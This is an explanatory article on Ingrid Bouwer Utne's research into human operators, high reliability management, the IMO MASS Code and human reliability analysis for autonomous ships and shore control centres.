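# Ingrid Bouwer Utne on human operators, high reliability and human–autonomy collaboration at sea

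## What do people still do when a ship is autonomous?

An autonomous ship can carry out some or all of its navigation without a person acting. Regulators and many researchers call it a maritime autonomous surface ship, or MASS. People still have a role. Some ships keep a crew on board for tasks the system cannot do. Others depend on a shore control centre, a room on land from which people supervise or steer the ship. Safety therefore depends partly on what those people can see, how well they understand it, and whether they can act in time.

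Ingrid Bouwer Utne, a professor of marine technology at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU), studies the risks of such systems. According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, she worked as an operations officer on two Norwegian frigates in the mid-1990s. She took a doctorate in safety, reliability and maintenance in 2007. In 2010, as a visiting scholar at Berkeley, she joined the Deepwater Horizon Study Group, which advised the US presidential commission on the Macondo blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. She became a full professor in 2011. Her main interest is operational risk, the risk that arises while a system is running. Her NTNU staff page, *Ingrid Bouwer Utne*, lists a current European Research Council project, BREACH, that connects risk models with decision support for human supervisors.

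### Four levels of autonomy

Utne (2017), in *NTNU Centre for Autonomous Marine Operations and Systems*, defines autonomy as a system's own ability to sense, perceive, analyse, communicate, plan, decide and act to reach its goals. Human operators assign those goals through a human-machine interface (the screens, alarms and controls between a person and a system). She adapted this from a 2008 definition by the US standards institute NIST. Utne treats uncrewed systems as only one kind of autonomous system, so a vessel with a full crew can also be highly autonomous.

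Utne sorts autonomy into four levels. At level 1, automatic operation or remote control, the operator directs every function, although engineers may have programmed some of them in advance. The system shows the operator its own state, the surroundings and its sensor data. Her example is the remotely operated vehicle (ROV), an uncrewed underwater vehicle used to inspect and repair equipment on the seabed. A pilot steers it, usually from a control room on a ship or an oil platform.

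At level 2, management by consent, the system recommends actions and prompts the operator for information or decisions at important points. It can also carry out many functions alone once the operator has delegated them, which helps when distance delays communication or limits bandwidth. Examples are an autonomous underwater vehicle (AUV) doing an inspection with a support vessel nearby, and dynamic positioning (DP), a computer system that holds a vessel in place with its thrusters.

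At level 3, management by exception, the system no longer waits for consent. It acts by itself where events move too fast for a person to respond, and alerts the operator only to exceptions. The operator may still override it, change its parameters or cancel an action, but only within set time limits. Utne places energy management systems, AUVs that monitor the ocean and, again, DP at this level. Listing DP at two levels seems right, because a level describes how a person and a system share a piece of work, and that can differ between functions of the same machine.

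A level 4, or highly autonomous, system plans and replans its own mission in an unstructured environment. The standard example is an AUV that surveys the ocean with no support vessel. A person may receive progress reports but is out of the loop. Utne makes an exception for crewed systems, where the operator stays in the loop as a supervisor who may intervene.

### Watching, steering and the move between them

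"The loop" can mean the control loop, in which the operator's commands steer the ship, or the supervisory loop, in which the system controls the ship and the operator only watches, ready to step in. A takeover is the operator's move from the supervisory loop to the control loop. An ROV pilot at level 1 doesn't need to take over because they are always steering. An operator at level 3 may spend a whole quiet watch in the supervisory loop, but if something goes wrong, they must first take over to respond.

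If a fishing boat crosses the path of an autonomous cargo ship and the ship's software miscalculates the boat's course, the operator ashore has to notice the boat, recognise the software's error, choose a manoeuvre and take command. The ship then needs time to turn. An officer who had been steering all along would already have done part of this work.

The missing part is mostly situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and foreseeing what comes next. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2018), in *On factors affecting autonomous ships operators performance in a Shore Control Center*, take these three levels from the human-factors researcher Mica Endsley and apply them to collisions. The operator detects another vessel at the first level, then at the second and third works out whether the two courses will cross and how likely a collision is. The manoeuvre comes only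 after that. Each level can fail separately. An operator can miss the other vessel, or see it and still misjudge where it will be in ten minutes.

Loss of situation awareness is already a problem on crewed ships. Ramos and colleagues mention a 2006 US Coast Guard report that listed it as a risk factor in 17 of the 25 events covered. In aviation, they note, 76% of pilots' situation awareness errors came from not perceiving needed information, and in some of those cases nobody had given the pilot that information. This matters a good deal for a shore control centre, where operators can't look out of a window or feel the ship roll and know only what the interface presents.

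Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, whom Ramos and colleagues cite, argue that people tend to be less aware of changes made by another agent, whether a machine or a colleague. If they are right, an operator supervising a ship could have a good camera feed and all the information a steering officer has, and still understand the situation less well.

### Would removing the crew remove the errors?

The usual safety argument for autonomous ships is that human error contributes to most accidents at sea, so ships that leave less for humans to do should have fewer accidents. Ramos and colleagues take their figures on human error from B. S. Dhillon's 2007 chapter "Human Error in Shipping". According to Dhillon, human error contributes to between 89% and 96% of ship collisions and to 79% of groundings of towing vessels, while human and organisational factors cause or influence over 80% of marine accidents.

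The argument has some support beyond these percentages, because life on board wears people down in ways that office work on land mostly does not. In a survey of Australian seafarers, 31% of the pilots slept less than four hours a day while on duty, and another 65% slept between four and six. In 2014, Utne and Mohammad Juned Akhtar estimated that a fatigued bridge team is about 16% more likely to run its ship aground than a rested one. Operators ashore can sleep at home and do not get seasick.

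Still, the percentages support weaker conclusions than people often draw from them. Dhillon's figures cover accidents to which an error contributed, but an accident can have several contributing causes, and removing one does not always prevent it. The broadest figure also includes organisational factors, and a company can understaff a shore control centre just as it can understaff a ship. A more serious problem is that accident statistics omit the accidents people prevent, such as when a watch officer spots a faulty radar reading and corrects for it. To know what happens when the officer leaves, one would need to count those cases as well. Utne's research on high reliability management, a framework for how control-room operators keep complex systems reliable, is largely about this unrecorded work.

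Ramos and colleagues accept that autonomy may bring the numbers down, but they argue that the operator has moved ashore, where errors are still possible and some of the causes are new. Operators there may have too much information or too little to do, and may slowly lose their ship-handling skills. Utne had similarly argued in 2017 that higher levels of autonomy may reduce errors of misjudgement but also bring a risk of complacency, in which operators who trust the system miss early signs of a critical deviation.

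The argument gives a reason to expect fewer errors of certain kinds, such as those caused by an officer's exhaustion, but not to expect that four in five accidents will be prevented. Whether the total number of accidents falls depends on how often the new arrangement fails, which cannot be determined from the old accident records.

### Meaningful human control

If a person ashore is supposed to be the safeguard, it matters whether they could actually prevent an accident. This concern underlies the term "meaningful human control", which became prominent in the debate over autonomous weapons and which writers on autonomous shipping have adopted. A person has meaningful control of a ship only if they can notice a problem, understand it and change the outcome in time. A job title and an override button are not enough by themselves. When the person supervises rather than steers, the same idea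 is called meaningful human oversight.

Shore control is meant to save labour, and it saves most if one person can look after several ships. MUNIN, a research project co-funded by the European Commission, designed a shore control centre in which each operator could supervise six uncrewed vessels. Critics argue that one person cannot stay adequately aware of several ships at once. Each ship has its own traffic, weather and machinery, so the operator has to keep track of each one separately, and a glance at a screen may not be enough to catch up on a ship after attending to others.

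Ramos and colleagues cite support for the worry from a white paper by the Advanced Autonomous Waterborne Applications initiative, which Rolls-Royce led. According to the white paper, information overload is a particular risk for operators who monitor several vessels. It adds that dissimilar ships are even harder to monitor, because an operator who switches from one to another may forget how they differ.

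This doesn't show that nobody can do it. An operator may have very little to do when six ships are in open water on a calm day. Problems arise when two ships need attention in the same few minutes, or when one needs a takeover while the operator is absorbed in another. How often that happens depends on the routes, the reliability of the ships and whether a colleague is free to help, so a ratio of ships to operators that is safe at one centre could be dangerous at another. Utne and her colleagues later used a simulator to study human error in shore control.

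### The MASS Code

In May 2026 the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, adopted the first international safety code for these ships. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026) applies to cargo ships with autonomous or remotely operated functions, including ships that still carry a crew. It also covers shore control centres ("remote operations centres" in the code).

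Under the Code, each ship should have exactly one human master responsible for it at all times, whatever the mode of operation. The master may work from shore when no one is on board, but should otherwise be on the ship. Crew and remote operators who manage the ship should be able to supervise the system, interpret its outputs, verify its decisions where appropriate, and intervene or override it. They should get "ample time and sufficient information" to establish situational awareness, which the Code defines in nearly Endsley's terms as perception, comprehension and projection. The override for the navigation system should be simple and independent of that system, and it should take effect immediately.

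The section headed "Human oversight and control" contains all the substance of meaningful human control. Its most demanding provision is that those who manage the ship should "always be able and prepared to take over" autonomous functions without risk to the outcome of the task, since operation without any human interaction has limitations. Taken literally, this rules out an operator who is inattentive or busy with another vessel. Yet the provisions on oversight don't define "ample time" in seconds. Remote operators should take part in validating the systems in realistic scenarios before certification, which may produce a usable number.

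The Code includes safeguards besides the human operator. Each ship should have an operational envelope, which describes its capabilities and limits, and should enter a predefined fallback state if it leaves that envelope. The fallback response should avoid harm to people, other ships and the environment until normal operation resumes.

IMO sets requirements for centres that operate several ships but no maximum number of ships per operator. Such a centre needs a minimum safe manning document for each ship and a watchkeeping plan approved by the national authorities concerned. If a centre's operators are approved to control one ship and the company adds a second, the authority may need to review the assumptions behind the approval. Workstations that present alerts from several ships should group the alerts by ship and let an operator pass those for selected ships to another workstation. During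 an emergency, dedicated operators should be able to take control of the affected ship until the emergency is over.

The Code is voluntary for now. It took effect on 1 July 2026, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), and governments are to try it out during an "experience-building phase". IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030, for entry into force on 1 January 2032. IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* notes that several delegations called this timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force.

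At the same session, the committee ran out of time to discuss a framework for the experience-building phase and left it to its next meeting, scheduled for 14 to 18 December (IMO, *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee*, 2026). In early December 2026, the Code is therefore in effect without an agreed method for collecting evidence on how it works. Some of the unresolved issues concern the operators directly. The Cook Islands objected that the draft gave the human element too little weight. Saudi Arabia proposed including human-automation interaction in the Code, but the committee postponed the proposal until the experience-building phase.

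## What does high reliability management show about operators?

The MASS Code depends on operators always being ready to take over from an automated system. High reliability management (HRM) came out of years of observing people who do similar work in another industry, and Utne uses it to describe what an operator has to be ready for.

The framework grew out of a dispute over whether serious accidents are avoidable. In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow proposed normal accidents theory. He argued that some technical systems are so complex and so tightly coupled (a fault in one part reaches the next before anyone can stop it) that accidents are inevitable. Roberts recalls in *Advancing Organizational Reliability* that she and her colleagues at Berkeley looked for organisations that seemed bound to have disasters but had not. They chose US Navy aircraft carriers, the air traffic control system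 and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. Such organisations trained continuously, kept backups, and in an emergency let whoever had the expertise make the decisions, whatever their rank. This work led to high reliability theory, according to which good organisation can prevent the accidents Perrow thought inevitable.

Roberts admits that researchers usually start with organisations they already believe are reliable, so they can't easily tell whether less fortunate organisations had the same habits.

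Much of this research also dealt with organisations that command their own operations. In *High Reliability and the Management of Critical Infrastructures*, Schulman, Roe and colleagues (2004) asked how organisations provide a reliable service without such command, when the parties have competing interests and conditions change fast. They studied California's electricity system after the state opened it to market forces. The California Independent System Operator managed the high-voltage grid, but companies with their own aims supplied the power. De Bruijne (2006), in *Networked reliability*, studied the same organisation and found that reliability increasingly depended on what people in the control room did in real time.

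In *High Reliability Management*, Roe and Schulman drew the general lesson from the grid that better design and technology can do only so much, and that skilled operators make up for the limits of both. These operators, whom they call reliability professionals, combine formal knowledge with experience and watch more of the system than their own task. Even Perrow recommended the book and thought its scheme would work for other systems.

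### The four performance modes

Roe and Schulman sort an operator's situation by how volatile the system is and how many options the operator has for responding, which gives four performance modes. The main risks below follow Koo and Utne (2025), who took them from Roe and Schulman for *Adapting High Reliability Management Framework for Enhancing Resilience in Autonomous Ships*.

| | High volatility | Low volatility |
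|---|---|---|
| **Many options** | **Just-in-time.** Misjudgement, because there are too many variables | **Just-in-case.** Complacency and inattention, because there is little stress |
| **Few options** | **Just-for-now.** Little room to manoeuvre, and errors that cascade | **Just-this-way.** Failure to meet command and control requirements |

Just-this-way is risky because it works only as long as everyone carries out the operators' orders. Grid operators, for example, may order power cuts to make the system less volatile and protect the rest of the network.

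To keep operations normal, operators have to move between modes as conditions change, and each move brings a different risk. Keeping a result steady can therefore require changing how the work is done. On the grid, for example, operators vary their methods because service must stay steady while supply and demand fluctuate.

Automation can make that harder. Schulman (2015), in *Transitioning to Autonomy*, describes how two software projects affected the California control room. The first, adopted in 2004, calculated the cheapest way to balance the grid every five minutes and relied less on the operators' judgement. Its early errors were obvious, such as a call for 5 million megawatts, roughly a hundred times California's peak demand. Later errors were harder to detect, and operators could no longer follow the logic of some instructions. They coped by skewing the demand forecasts they entered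 into the program, and the software engineers then used these workarounds to tune it.

The second project automated a day-ahead market, and one operator complained that it squeezed every spare megawatt out of the system. Spare capacity gives an operator options, so software that removes it to save money pushes the operator towards the bottom row of the table, even when the software works as intended.

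Schulman expects automation to improve reliability where there are few variables to control, conditions are fairly steady, and control and feedback must be fast. It is riskier where there are many variables, conditions vary a lot, and predicting the system takes experience. Dynamic positioning (DP) falls in between, because its thrusters need fast and constant correction but the sea is unsteady.

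### From the grid to the North Sea

*High reliability management and control operator risks in autonomous marine systems* (Utne, Schjølberg and Roe, 2019) applies HRM to remotely operated vehicles (ROVs), at level 1 of Utne's four levels of autonomy, and to DP, at levels 2 to 3. In a 2017 account of the study, Utne describes how researchers observed and interviewed people on a North Sea vessel during subsea inspection and repair work in autumn 2016. The team also drew on incident reports and accident models.

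The two systems often work together, with DP keeping the ship in place while the ROV works on the seabed. They fail very differently. If something disrupts an ROV job, the crew aborts it. The main cost is extra ship time, but the cost is much higher if the client has shut down oil or gas production for the work. An ROV operation fails outright when the vehicle or the subsea equipment suffers major damage and work can't resume without extensive repairs and help from shore.

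A disruption to DP starts with alarms and may end in an aborted job. But DP fails when the ship loses position, either because it drifts with the wind and current or because its own thrusters drive it away. The ship can then lose the ROV or hit a nearby platform. An ROV pilot who has done everything right can still lose the vehicle because of trouble on the bridge.

The main finding of the 2019 paper is that these operations have several distinct states, which vary across two or three levels of autonomy, and that each state has significantly different risks to manage in real time. A designer who knows only that a DP system runs at level 3 can't tell what its operator most needs at a given moment. Fieldwork is a good way to discover such states, but measuring how often operators fail in each requires other methods.

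The ROV case has partly changed since 2016, because some pilots now work on land and depend on a communication link to the ship as well as on its position. A 2025 report for Havtil, Norway's offshore safety regulator, describes land-based control of ROVs launched from this type of vessel as common practice.

### One job in four modes

An invented example illustrates how the modes work. A vessel holds position on DP above a subsea well while its ROV closes some valves. The sea is calm, and spare thrusters and generators give the DP operator many ways to deal with trouble, so the operator is in the just-in-case mode. The danger is that the operator stops looking closely and misses, for example, that the system has stopped using one of its position sensors.

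By the afternoon the wind is gusting and has shifted to the side of the ship. The operator still has options, such as turning the bow into the wind, starting another generator or asking the pilot to bring the ROV up. But the operation is now in just-in-time mode, and the difficulty is choosing well while conditions keep changing. Turning the ship, for example, would ease the load on the thrusters but might drag the ROV's cable towards the well.

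Then a thruster fails while the others are close to full power. In this just-for-now mode, the operator can only delay the problem. Cutting power to the crane would free up power for the thrusters, but the crane is holding a load, so cutting its power could cause another emergency.

The crew secures the load, and towards evening the wind drops. The thruster is still not working, and the ship's operating guidelines now allow the crew only to recover the ROV and leave. This is the just-this-way mode. With one valve left and production shut down, the main risk is that the client's representative persuades the crew to finish the job first. The DP system has stayed at the same level of autonomy all day.

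Operators do miss these changes. *Lack of planning and situational awareness*, published by IMCA, the trade association for marine contractors, describes an incident in which a DP operator was alone at the console during a subsea lift. The vessel was close to a Christmas tree, the assembly of valves on top of a well. Alarms warned that power was running short, but he neither told the senior operator nor asked for more generators. Wind and current were pushing the ship towards the tree, but he didn't realise that the situation was becoming critical. The vessel's guidelines hadn't helped, because they left out the power the ROV and cranes would use. In HRM's terms, he was still working in just-in-case mode after the ship had left that mode.

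### Less misjudgement, more complacency

Utne expects that more autonomy may reduce misjudgement but raise the risk of complacency, which fits this scheme. If the software handles gusts by itself, the operator spends less of the day in just-in-time mode, where misjudgement is the main risk, and more in just-in-case mode, where the main risk is complacency.

The two risks are linked, so this trade-off may not be a good one. The operator who grew inattentive during the quiet hours also has to act when the thruster fails, and missing a warning in just-in-case mode can leave fewer options later. Utne presented the trade-off as a possibility and gave no rates for either kind of error, so it doesn't establish which level of autonomy is safest. She and her colleagues later used a simulator to measure the effect of long periods of monitoring.

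Utne proposed to help operators with online risk models, which update the risk estimate during the operation. Her reason lies partly in how she defines risk. Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick's classic 1981 definition lists undesired events *e*, each with a probability *p* and consequences *c*. She presents it alongside a 2013 definition by the risk researcher Terje Aven, in which risk consists of hazardous events *a*, their consequences *c* and a measure of uncertainty *q*, all given background knowledge *k*. If a thruster fails, *k* changes, and an estimate made in the planning office is out of date.

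For new systems, the knowledge *k* is limited from the start. *Risk management of autonomous marine systems and operations* (2017), which Utne wrote with Asgeir Sørensen and Schjølberg, attributes the emerging risks to a lack of knowledge and operating experience, and to the difficulty of verifying that such systems perform safely. Utne wanted manufacturers to have an overall strategy for safety requirements and authorities to regulate the technology more proactively. The IMO adopted the MASS Code more than eight years later.

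### Thirty seconds to save the ship

HRM describes what good operators do, but they need enough time to do it. Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, including Utne, examined whether DP operators have that time in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*. They interviewed four people with 15 years or more of DP experience, studied the manual of the most common DP supplier on the Norwegian continental shelf, and observed operations in simulators. They used an eight-level scale of autonomy, different from Utne's own, and placed DP at level 5, where the computer acts and then informs the person.

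In the division of tasks the study describes, software calculates the force needed to hold the ship in position, divides it among the thrusters and makes sure they have power. The operator and the software share responsibility for detecting a change in position. If something goes wrong, the operator has to diagnose it, decide what to do and intervene. This division seems sensible in principle, since computers are better at fast, repetitive calculation and people are better at judgement and improvisation.

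Operators typically watch the system for six hours at a stretch, sometimes twelve, with little else to do, but must take over when the software fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. In supply or lifting work, a movement of a few metres can already be a loss of position, which leaves seconds to respond. In drilling, or when a tanker is loading oil, the ship may have 40 to 100 metres to spare, and the operator often has 30 to 60 seconds.

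Hogenboom and colleagues then estimated the probability that an operator fails to prevent or recover from a loss of position. They used Petro-HRA, a human reliability analysis method for the oil and gas industry. It starts from a basic error probability of 0.01 and multiplies this by a number for each performance-shaping factor, a condition that makes error more or less likely. Leaving out the factors they set at 1, their conservative estimate was:

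0.01 × 50 (time) × 25 (threat stress) × 15 (training) × 50 (interface) × 10 (attitudes and management support) × 0.5 (teamwork) = 46,875

A probability can't be higher than 1, so they set it to 1 and concluded that the operator can't count as a barrier against losing position.

Taken literally, this is too strong, because it would mean that no operator ever catches a drifting ship, and the study didn't test that. The mildest multipliers the team considered would still give 625, so the method can't distinguish a bad situation from a hopeless one here. The method also multiplies time pressure and stress as if they were separate, although a deadline of a few seconds surely adds to the stress. Hogenboom and colleagues call the estimate very conservative and the results mainly qualitative, and they want a new analysis for any specific case.

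The multipliers are more useful as a guide to what needs fixing. Time and the interface have the worst ones. An operator may have to click through several screens to find the necessary information, and can miss the important alarm when many go off at once. Training is a problem partly because DP is so reliable. The study cites a rate of 2.9 losses of position per 100,000 hours on DP for ships with redundant systems. Some operators have therefore never dealt with a loss of position, and the usual tabletop exercises give them no hands-on practice.

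Hogenboom and colleagues recommend simulator training and displays that show the system's limits and how the risk is developing. They also suggest adaptive automation, which hands control back to the operator at set intervals or after certain events to keep them involved. But if no human could respond in time, they would either give up the operation or automate the response as well.

An operator who keeps a power grid running may be close to useless as a last defence on a DP vessel. I think this is mostly because the operator has less time to respond on the vessel.

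The grid software worked in five-minute steps, whereas a DP operator may have less than one minute for the entire response. Schulman recommends matching a system's speed to the judgement it requires, by letting automation act where people are too slow to reach safety and slowing the system down where their judgement matters.

### The four modes in a shore control centre

Koo and Utne apply high reliability management (HRM) to shore control centres for uncrewed cargo ships to identify the characteristics that make a centre resilient, meaning able to withstand disruption, adapt and recover. In a database search in November 2024, they found 33 articles on remote operation, autonomous ships and human factors. After excluding conference papers, they derived 16 characteristics from the remaining 15 journal articles.

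They then matched the characteristics to each mode based on its main risk. Decision support and flexible workload sharing belong to just-in-time, where operators may misjudge a crowded situation. Vigilance and good information management help in just-in-case. Emergency management and adaptive training help in just-for-now, and ergonomic design helps in just-this-way. Situation awareness appears in every mode except just-this-way. That omission is questionable because an operator following a fixed procedure still has to notice when it no longer fits.

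The mapping also leaves three of the 16 characteristics without a mode. One of them is system redundancy, which five of the 15 articles support. In HRM, the number of options an operator has is one of the two factors that define a mode, and backup systems are an obvious source of options. Koo and Utne also assign system coordination to just-in-case in their text but to just-this-way in their table.

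They point out a more important gap themselves. The 16 characteristics don't include learning, although it is one of the four cornerstones of resilience engineering, a field they draw on. They suggest that learning may be implicit in training and error mitigation, or that the literature concentrates on immediate needs. Near-miss analysis and incident reports could fill the gap. The gap matters a great deal for HRM because Roe and Schulman's operators owed much of their skill to experience, and shore control centres have had little time to gain any.

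Koo and Utne leave empirical validation to future work. Their list is reasonable to test, but it isn't evidence that a centre with these characteristics has fewer accidents, or even that operators ashore move through the same four modes. Roe and Schulman could watch a control room at work for years before they described it, and the people they watched ran a single grid. An operator with six ships could have five in just-in-case and one in just-for-now, and the mapping doesn't cover how to work in both modes at once.

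## How can an operator fail to prevent a collision?

An operator on shore must complete a chain of small tasks to keep a ship from colliding, and can fail at any of them. Ramos, Utne and Mosleh (2019) identified these tasks in *Collision avoidance on maritime autonomous surface ships*. By then researchers had worked extensively on sensors and collision-avoidance software, but they had rarely asked what operators in a shore control centre would have to do.

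Their method, hierarchical task analysis, divides a goal into tasks and then divides those tasks again. A plan at each level gives the order of the tasks and the conditions for doing them. *Collision Risk Analysis of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships Considering Mental Workload* (Liu and Che, 2026) summarises the sequence of tasks that Ramos's group arrived at in this and later work. During normal sailing, the operator monitors the ship and watches for collision alerts. After an alert, the operator collects information about both vessels and assesses the manoeuvre that the ship's software proposes. If the operator agrees, the ship carries it out. If the operator disagrees, or the software has found no manoeuvre, the operator switches to manual control, plans a safe path and enters the commands. The operator may also have to contact the other ship, or the vessel traffic service that monitors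 shipping from the coast.

Ramos and colleagues sorted these tasks with the information–decision–action model, which Smidts, Shen and Mosleh published in 1997 to describe how nuclear power plant operators behave. The model distinguishes between failing to see the other ship, seeing it but choosing a bad manoeuvre, and choosing a good manoeuvre but entering the wrong command.

Each task then has a possible human failure event, in which the operator fails to do something that the system's safety depends on. *Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) counts 22 errors in the 2019 analysis. Some concern information, such as misreading it, failing to recognise an object or failing to identify the source of an alert. Others concern action, such as giving a command too late, giving the wrong command or giving the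 right command to the wrong ship.

The last of these hardly exists on a ship's bridge, where the wheel steers only one ship. In a centre where each operator supervises six, it could put two ships in danger, because one stays on its collision course while another turns for no reason. Better seamanship training would not prevent this error, since the operator may have understood the situation perfectly, but a screen that makes it obvious which ship the operator is controlling might.

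The total of 22 depends on the scope of the analysis and on how finely the analyst divides the work. Cheng and colleagues cite an earlier study of their own that lists 190 errors in the remote operation of autonomous ships. A list of possible errors does not give their frequency, which human reliability analysis would have to estimate. The 2019 paper offers a starting point for that analysis.

A task analysis also misses anything outside the tasks. Wróbel, Gil and Montewka (2020), in *Identifying research directions of a remotely-controlled merchant ship*, compared the 2019 paper with a diagram of 46 interactions that affect the safety of such a ship, from international law down to the rudder. They matched the paper's statements to 21 of them, including procedures and training. They found no match for commercial pressure, company audits, or the step at which the engine and rudder change the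 ship's motion, which could fail even if the operator did everything right.

*Safety Science* published the 2019 paper and, in 2020, a comment on it, *Comments to the article by Ramos et al.* (volume 121, pages 603–605).

### Four factors behind the errors

Human reliability analysis uses performance-shaping factors to explain why a competent operator would make an error. In their 2018 review of the literature on autonomous ships, Ramos and colleagues found that writers repeatedly discussed four possible influences on operators ashore: information overload, loss of situation awareness, skill degradation and boredom.

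More information helps an operator up to a point, after which performance falls rapidly. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, so many alarms went off within a few minutes that they overwhelmed the operators. Even a single ship could overload an operator ashore, because the centre has to replace what an officer on board would see and feel with more data on a screen. Leaving the data out would protect the operator from overload but reduce their situation awareness.

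Skill degradation is the loss of a skill through disuse, and it affects judgement as well as manual dexterity. Airline pilots already have this problem because reliable automation has turned much of their work into monitoring. The loss may matter most just after the automation fails, when the operator needs the skill again.

Boredom can make people slower to respond. In a simulated radar task from 1975, response times rose significantly among participants who found the work monotonous and fell among the others. In another study, 92% of people who operated uncrewed aircraft reported moderate to total boredom. Ships are slower than aircraft and spend longer in open water, so boredom could well be worse in shore control.

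The usual methods have no factor called "boredom" or "skill degradation", so an analyst has to match these influences to factors the methods do have. The table shows where Ramos and colleagues place three of the four influences in SPAR-H, a method from the nuclear industry; IDAC, a version of the information–decision–action model for crews; and Phoenix, a newer method that Mosleh helped develop.

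| | SPAR-H | IDAC | Phoenix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Information overload** | Stress | Passive information load | Passive information load |
| **Skill degradation** | Experience and training | Knowledge and experience; skills | Knowledge, experience and skill |
| **Boredom** | Stress; fitness for duty | Attention; alertness; stress; morale, motivation and attitude; fatigue | Attention; morale, motivation and attitude; stress |

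Situation awareness is usually a result of other factors. Training affects whether an operator can judge that two courses will cross, while fatigue and attention affect whether they see the other ship. An analyst who adds "poor situation awareness" as a separate factor risks counting the same problem twice.

Boredom could also be counted twice in SPAR-H, which uses multipliers as Petro-HRA does. This would happen if a dull shift made the analyst raise the multipliers for both stress and fitness for duty. Phoenix instead uses a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability that depends on its causes. Such a network could represent boredom as lowering attention, which makes the operator more likely to miss a ship. Ramos and colleagues did not offer a finished set of factors for shore control, but they wanted one based on cognitive science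 and input from operators.

### Analysing the ship and the operator together

The operator's tasks depend on what the ship's system does. To account for this, Ramos, Thieme, Utne and Mosleh introduced the Human-System Interaction in Autonomy (H-SIA) method in *Human-system concurrent task analysis for maritime autonomous surface ship operation and safety* (2019). They intended it to cover ships whose level of autonomy changes during a voyage, which earlier methods handled badly.

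The analyst first studies the scenario, the ship and its level of autonomy, then draws an event sequence diagram. The diagram begins with an initiating event, such as another vessel appearing on a collision course. It branches at each important event according to the outcome, until every branch reaches an end state such as a collision or a safe passage. H-SIA supplies questions for building the diagram. For example, if the system can send an alarm, the diagram needs a branch for it.

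The second part, concurrent task analysis, describes what each agent, whether a person or the autonomous system, must do for those events to go well. Thieme, Ramos and colleagues (2023) set out the steps in *New Design Solutions and Procedures for Ensuring Meaningful Human Control*. The analyst names the agents and their overall task, turns the events in the diagram into high-level tasks, and then divides these into smaller ones. Some of the high-level tasks are parallel tasks, which an agent performs all the time, such as monitoring.

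*Concurrent Task Analysis for Autonomous Systems Safety*, from the Garrick Institute for the Risk Sciences, points out that this division could go on indefinitely without a rule for when to stop. Reading another ship's speed, for example, could be divided into finding the right part of the screen, looking at it and recognising each digit. In H-SIA, the analyst divides a task until it belongs to only one phase of the information–decision–action model and its links to other tasks are explicit. These links involve two kinds of task. An interface task needs something from another agent or sends something to it. The outcome of a trigger task determines whether a later task has to happen.

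The task "respond to the alert", for example, is too broad. It includes hearing the alert (information), judging whether to step in (decision) and pressing a button (action), so it becomes three tasks. Hearing the alert is an interface task, because the ship's system must send it first. Judging is a trigger task, because the operator presses the button only after judging it necessary.

H-SIA applies the same three phases to the machine, which also collects data, selects a response and carries it out. This lets an analyst describe the ship's failure to detect a boat and the operator's failure to notice it in the same terms, and so connect them.

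Designers can use the result before anyone has made a mistake. Thieme and colleagues suggest a table that lists the agents' steps in parallel and the information they exchange. A designer can use this table to write operating procedures and work out what the operator's screen must show. *Human-System Concurrent Task Analysis* (2020) applies the same approach to partly autonomous ROVs that inspect equipment on the seabed.

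### How one failure causes another

In *A generic approach to analysing failures in human–system interaction in autonomy* (2020), the same four researchers added fault trees to H-SIA. A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. At an "or" gate, any one cause is enough, and at an "and" gate, all must occur. Their trees combine the failures of the ship and the operator, so an analyst can follow a failure from one agent's task to the other's.

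As an invented example, suppose the ship's software and the operator each miss one crossing boat in 100. If their failures are independent, the probability that both miss the same boat is 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. But if the operator's display shows only boats that the software has detected, the operator misses every boat the software misses, however attentive they are. The probability that both miss a boat is then one in 100, the same as for the software alone.

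A list of operator errors would record this as "fails to detect a boat", just as it would if the operator had been looking away. That entry would point to more training or vigilance as the remedy, but the operator needs a separate source of information, such as an unprocessed camera picture.

Failures also pass from the operator to the machine. If an operator sends a command to the wrong ship, that ship's system may carry it out correctly, and an analysis of the software alone would then find no fault.

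Liu and Che, of Beihang University in China, build on the task analyses and fault trees of Ramos's group to study another kind of dependence, in which several operator errors share a cause. In their model, that cause is a high mental workload. They score the visual, auditory, cognitive and physical demands of the operator's tasks and treat a total above 25 as too high. An overloaded operator may misread some information and skip other information, so the two errors are not independent. An error can also add to the workload. An operator who rejects a good manoeuvre from the software has to take manual control, which is more work than supervising.

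The threshold comes from general research on workload, and the right one for a shore control centre could be different. The dependence between tasks seems hard to dispute, because an operator who is struggling with one task will probably perform worse on the next.

### Two boats in a canal

Cheng and colleagues applied H-SIA to *milliAmpere2*, an autonomous passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim. They used a simulated copy of the ferry, which is 8.4 metres long and travels at 3 knots. The other simulated boats are 7 metres long and travel along the canal at about 5 knots.

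When a boat comes within 40 metres, the ferry detects it, slows down and stops to let it pass. In the scenario, this puts the ferry on a collision course with a second boat. If the operator doesn't step in, the second boat hits the ferry.

Stopping is a common fallback for an autonomous vessel. Thieme and colleagues include stopping and holding position among four "minimum risk conditions" for a planned ferry in the Norwegian town of Florø. Whether a fallback is safe depends on the traffic as well as on the ferry. Stopping makes sense when a ferry's navigation system has failed in empty water, but in the canal it creates the danger.

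The event sequence diagram makes the ferry responsible for avoiding one boat and the operator responsible when there are two or more. The operator must detect both boats, take over and steer clear of them. The takeover and the manoeuvre can each be adequate, inadequate or a failure. Concurrent task analysis divides this work into seven basic tasks:

| Operator's task | Possible error | What the ferry's system must do |
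|---|---|---|
| Keep monitoring the screens | Does not monitor them regularly | Send data |
| Detect boats on a collision course | Does not detect them correctly or in time | – |
| Hear or see an alarm | Does not notice it in time | Send the alarm |
| Press the takeover button | Does not press it in time | Switch to manual control |
| Assess the risk of collision | Does not assess it correctly or in time | – |
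| Choose a strategy | Does not choose a proper one | – |
| Steer with the joystick | Does not steer properly | Carry out the commands |

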